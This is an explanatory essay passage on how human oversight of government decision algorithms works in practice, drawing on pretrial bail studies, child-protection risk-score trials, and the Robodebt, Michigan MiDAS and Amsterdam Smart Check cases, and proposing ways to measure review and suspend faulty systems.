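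Judges who override an algorithm do not necessarily make better decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a US city where judges rejected 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of those to detain one. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same share of defendants to release.

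The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. They released fewer people in the sessions after they heard that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The best 10% of judges beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They seem to have used facts it lacked, such as whether a defendant had a drug problem or could afford bail.

### Evidence from child protection

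Child protection has some of the best evidence that people and algorithms can work well together. For *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in which teams of social workers in Colorado decided which of 4,681 reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of these families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child going into foster care.

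Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children in that group, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them time searching through a family's history, so they could pay more attention to recent changes. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this estimate depends on a statistical reconstruction because the algorithm did not decide alone for any group of families in the trial.

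*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another trial, with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

In Douglas County, Colorado, a similar score hardly affected decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of recorded meetings about 207 referrals, some of which came with a score, and identifies only two decisions that a high score changed. Caseworkers regarded middling scores as useless, and one said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score contradicted them, they usually dismissed it as a product of old records or missing context.

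Sometimes they were right, because the program had no information about the new allegation. They also misunderstood parts of the program. Several assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, but the program did not use criminal records.

Part of the difference may be because the Douglas County teams were told to form an initial view before they opened the score, so the score could not guide their reading of the file. The recordings also cover only one county, early in the tool's use, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching.

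### Whether oversight rules protect the wrong party

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require a person to oversee a government algorithm. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed tools. An agency or supplier can answer criticism of a model by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker who did not choose the tool and may not be able to reject its results.

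The child protection trials count against the claim about ability, at least for experienced teams that have useful information of their own and time to discuss it, but not against the claim about legitimacy. An agency could cite the Colorado results to defend a very different system, in which officials work alone and confirm hundreds of cases a day. TechDispatch (2025), a data protection briefing, lists common but mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and a suitable way to override the system.

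Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed. This would take time, and a legislature could hardly examine every minor tool. But it is reasonable to ask for a trial like the one in Colorado when a system affects people's income or liberty.

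### Measuring whether review is real

The easiest statistic for agencies to publish is the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is suspicious, but a higher rate is not necessarily better. If the heating ministry's program recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and officials override 100 of the 1,000, the override rate is 10% whether they caught all of the wrong refusals or none.

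| Invented example: 1,000 recommended refusals | No overrides | Random overrides | Careful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that officials correct | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Correct refusals that officials wrongly reverse | 0 | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong results at the end | 100 | 180 | 40 |

Both groups of officials override the program in 10% of cases, but one nearly doubles the number of mistakes. To tell them apart, the ministry needs an independent reviewer to decide a sample of the same cases again, including those where the official agreed with the program. It could also slip files with known errors into the queue and count how many the officials catch, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons.

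Review times are easier to interpret if they vary with the difficulty of the case. The Douglas County teams averaged about 12 minutes per referral, with a range of 1 to 40 minutes. The quick reviews mostly involved families with no history and a plainly minor allegation. Officials who spend the same few seconds on simple and complicated files are probably not reading them.

Douglas County's procedure also suggests a better way to measure a program's influence on officials. If officials must enter a provisional answer before they see the program's, the log shows how often they changed their answer after seeing it, and in which direction. An agency may not want to do this for every case, since the Colorado trial suggests that early access to the score can help, but it could do it for a random tenth of cases.

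Reversal rates, the share of appeals that succeed, measure a later stage. They are hard to interpret on their own because people choose whether to appeal. A high rate could mean that the original decisions were poor, or that only people with very strong cases appealed. If few appeals succeed, the decisions may have been good, or the appeal officer may have used the same faulty data and reached the same answer.

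### Robodebt and the rulings that changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an agency can lose appeals for years and keep using the same method. From 2015 the government compared people's benefit records with tax office records of their yearly income. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, so where people did not supply payslips, the program divided their yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

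For example, someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed a benefit for the other half, had an annual income of 26,000 dollars. Averaging spread this evenly over the year at 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the person appeared to have hidden 1,000 dollars of earnings each time they claimed. They then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier.

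Anyone could reproduce the calculation by hand, but the assumption behind it was wrong, and government lawyers had questioned it before the scheme began. From March 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that an averaged income could not establish a debt. The department recalculated those people's debts but kept averaging other people's incomes. It did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, whose decisions were public. First-tier decisions were not public, so later claimants could not learn from them that others had already won the same argument.

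The government responded similarly to court cases. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, it recalculated her debt as zero, leaving the court nothing to decide. But in Deanna Amato's case, the government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that her debt had no legal basis, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. This was 32 months after the tribunal's first known ruling on the point. A judge later found that the government had claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people on this basis and had collected about 751 million.

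The Commonwealth Ombudsman had also investigated the scheme in 2017 and recommended improvements to its fairness and its letters, but did not rule on whether it was lawful. The Royal Commission found in July 2023 that officials had misled the Ombudsman, which shows how a reviewer who depends on the agency for documents can miss even a basic legal flaw.

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations. One, according to Mondaq, was that departments explain on their websites, in plain language, that they automate decisions and how the process works. The commission also called for a consistent legal framework for automation, a body to audit automated decisions, and access for independent experts to business rules and algorithms. It wanted the department to identify tribunal decisions that raised important legal questions, and the tribunal to publish them.

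Parliament has enacted the part about tribunals. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024. It must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy, and its president can alert ministers to systemic problems. Parliament also revived the Administrative Review Council, which monitors the whole appeals system. Progress on automation has been slower. The government consulted on a general framework in late 2024, and the duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies does not start until 10 December 2026.

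### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The program compared claimants' records with employers' and sent claimants a questionnaire when the records didn't match. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If a claimant didn't answer in time, the program could issue a fraud finding without an official looking at the case. The penalty could reach four times the disputed amount, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

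People could appeal a fraud finding, but this was of little use to those who first heard of it after the deadline had passed. The agency re-examined its findings only after a federal lawsuit and pressure from members of Congress. It published the results in 2017.

| Who made the fraud finding, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
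| The program with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, but they may have handled different kinds of cases, so their involvement may not explain all of the difference. Even with staff involved, more than four in ten fraud accusations were false. An official who sees only the discrepancy the program found, and not the claimant's side, has little basis for rejecting the program's finding.

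By August 2017 the agency had repaid about $21 million. People who had gone bankrupt or lost their homes also wanted compensation, but the state argued that they could not sue for it. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court ruled that they could, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. The re-examination was more effective than appeals because the agency looked at every fraud finding, including those against people who had never complained.

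### How Amsterdam withdrew Smart Check

Amsterdam found the faults in its welfare model, Smart Check, before adopting it. The model was meant to help decide which benefit applications needed further investigation. The city chose a model whose workings people could inspect, limited it to 15 characteristics and left out nationality and gender. It also consulted outside experts and its Participation Council, which represents people on benefits.

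In tests, an early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The developers adjusted the weight of past cases in the training data, which largely removed the difference. The Participation Council still objected because its members doubted that fraud was common enough to justify the project and did not think applicants should be treated as suspects. The city heard their objections but went ahead with a pilot in 2023.

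The results changed when the model assessed roughly 1,600 real applications over three months. It now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November. It could do so without an applicant first winning an appeal because it had decided in advance what to measure and a politician was willing to act on the results.

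This is close to what Green proposes, except that the Participation Council could advise but not refuse. Smart Check had passed a test on old data, so the case also shows that such a test is not enough. Withdrawing Smart Check did not make the remaining system fair, however. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, and the first version of Smart Check was trained on their past investigations to identify whom to suspect.

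### The American duty to offer appeals

The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum on federal AI requires agencies to give people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Like the other safeguards, this requirement does not apply if an agency decides that its system is not high-impact. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish how many people appeal, how many succeed or what the agency changes afterwards, so an agency could comply while rejecting every appeal.

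In 2023, private insurers in the US federal Medicare programme refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment, in full or in part. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed about 82% of those they reconsidered. The figures do not distinguish refusals that involved an algorithm. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 2.8 million unchallenged refusals would have been reversed on appeal, so the 82% alone does not show whether the review system worked well.

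### From one appeal to the whole system

An agency that loses an appeal usually has to correct only that decision. Other claimants benefit if the ruling becomes public, if the agency has to look for similar cases, or if someone can stop it from using the system in the meantime.

Publishing rulings is the easiest of these measures. It would have let Robodebt's later claimants copy an argument that had already succeeded, and let journalists count the cases the department lost. But an agency can keep a legal point out of the published rulings by conceding whenever a claimant looks likely to win, as the Australian government did with Masterton. A tribunal could close this gap by recording the ground for each concession and reporting how often each ground recurs.

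A duty to re-examine similar cases helps people who never appealed, provided that the agency's logs are good enough to identify them. In British social security, however, when a court finds that the government has misread a benefit rule, section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998 generally limits other claimants to payments from the date of the ruling. This protects the budget from old claims, but it also means that a department can save money by delaying a test case. A duty to re-examine would help claimants much less unless it also covered payments for the period before the ruling.

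The power to suspend a system matters most while a dispute is unresolved, because Robodebt and MiDAS did most of their damage between the first warnings and the last ruling. The agency is the least likely to use that power, since it would be admitting a mistake. An ombudsman can usually only recommend a change, as the dispute over Australia's aged-care algorithm shows, and an appeal can delay a court's order for years, as in South Africa. A legislature could instead set the conditions for suspension in advance. For example, it could require an agency to pause a system if independent reviewers found more than a stated share of wrong refusals in a random sample, and to restart it only with an auditor's agreement.

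Suspending a system can also hurt people. Switching off a program that pays a grant could leave millions of people waiting, whereas nobody would have gone without income if the Australian government had paused its debt notices. When a program becomes unreliable, the agency could let it keep approving claims but send every refusal to a person until the agency finds the fault. Canada's visa triage system already leaves every refusal to an officer in normal use.
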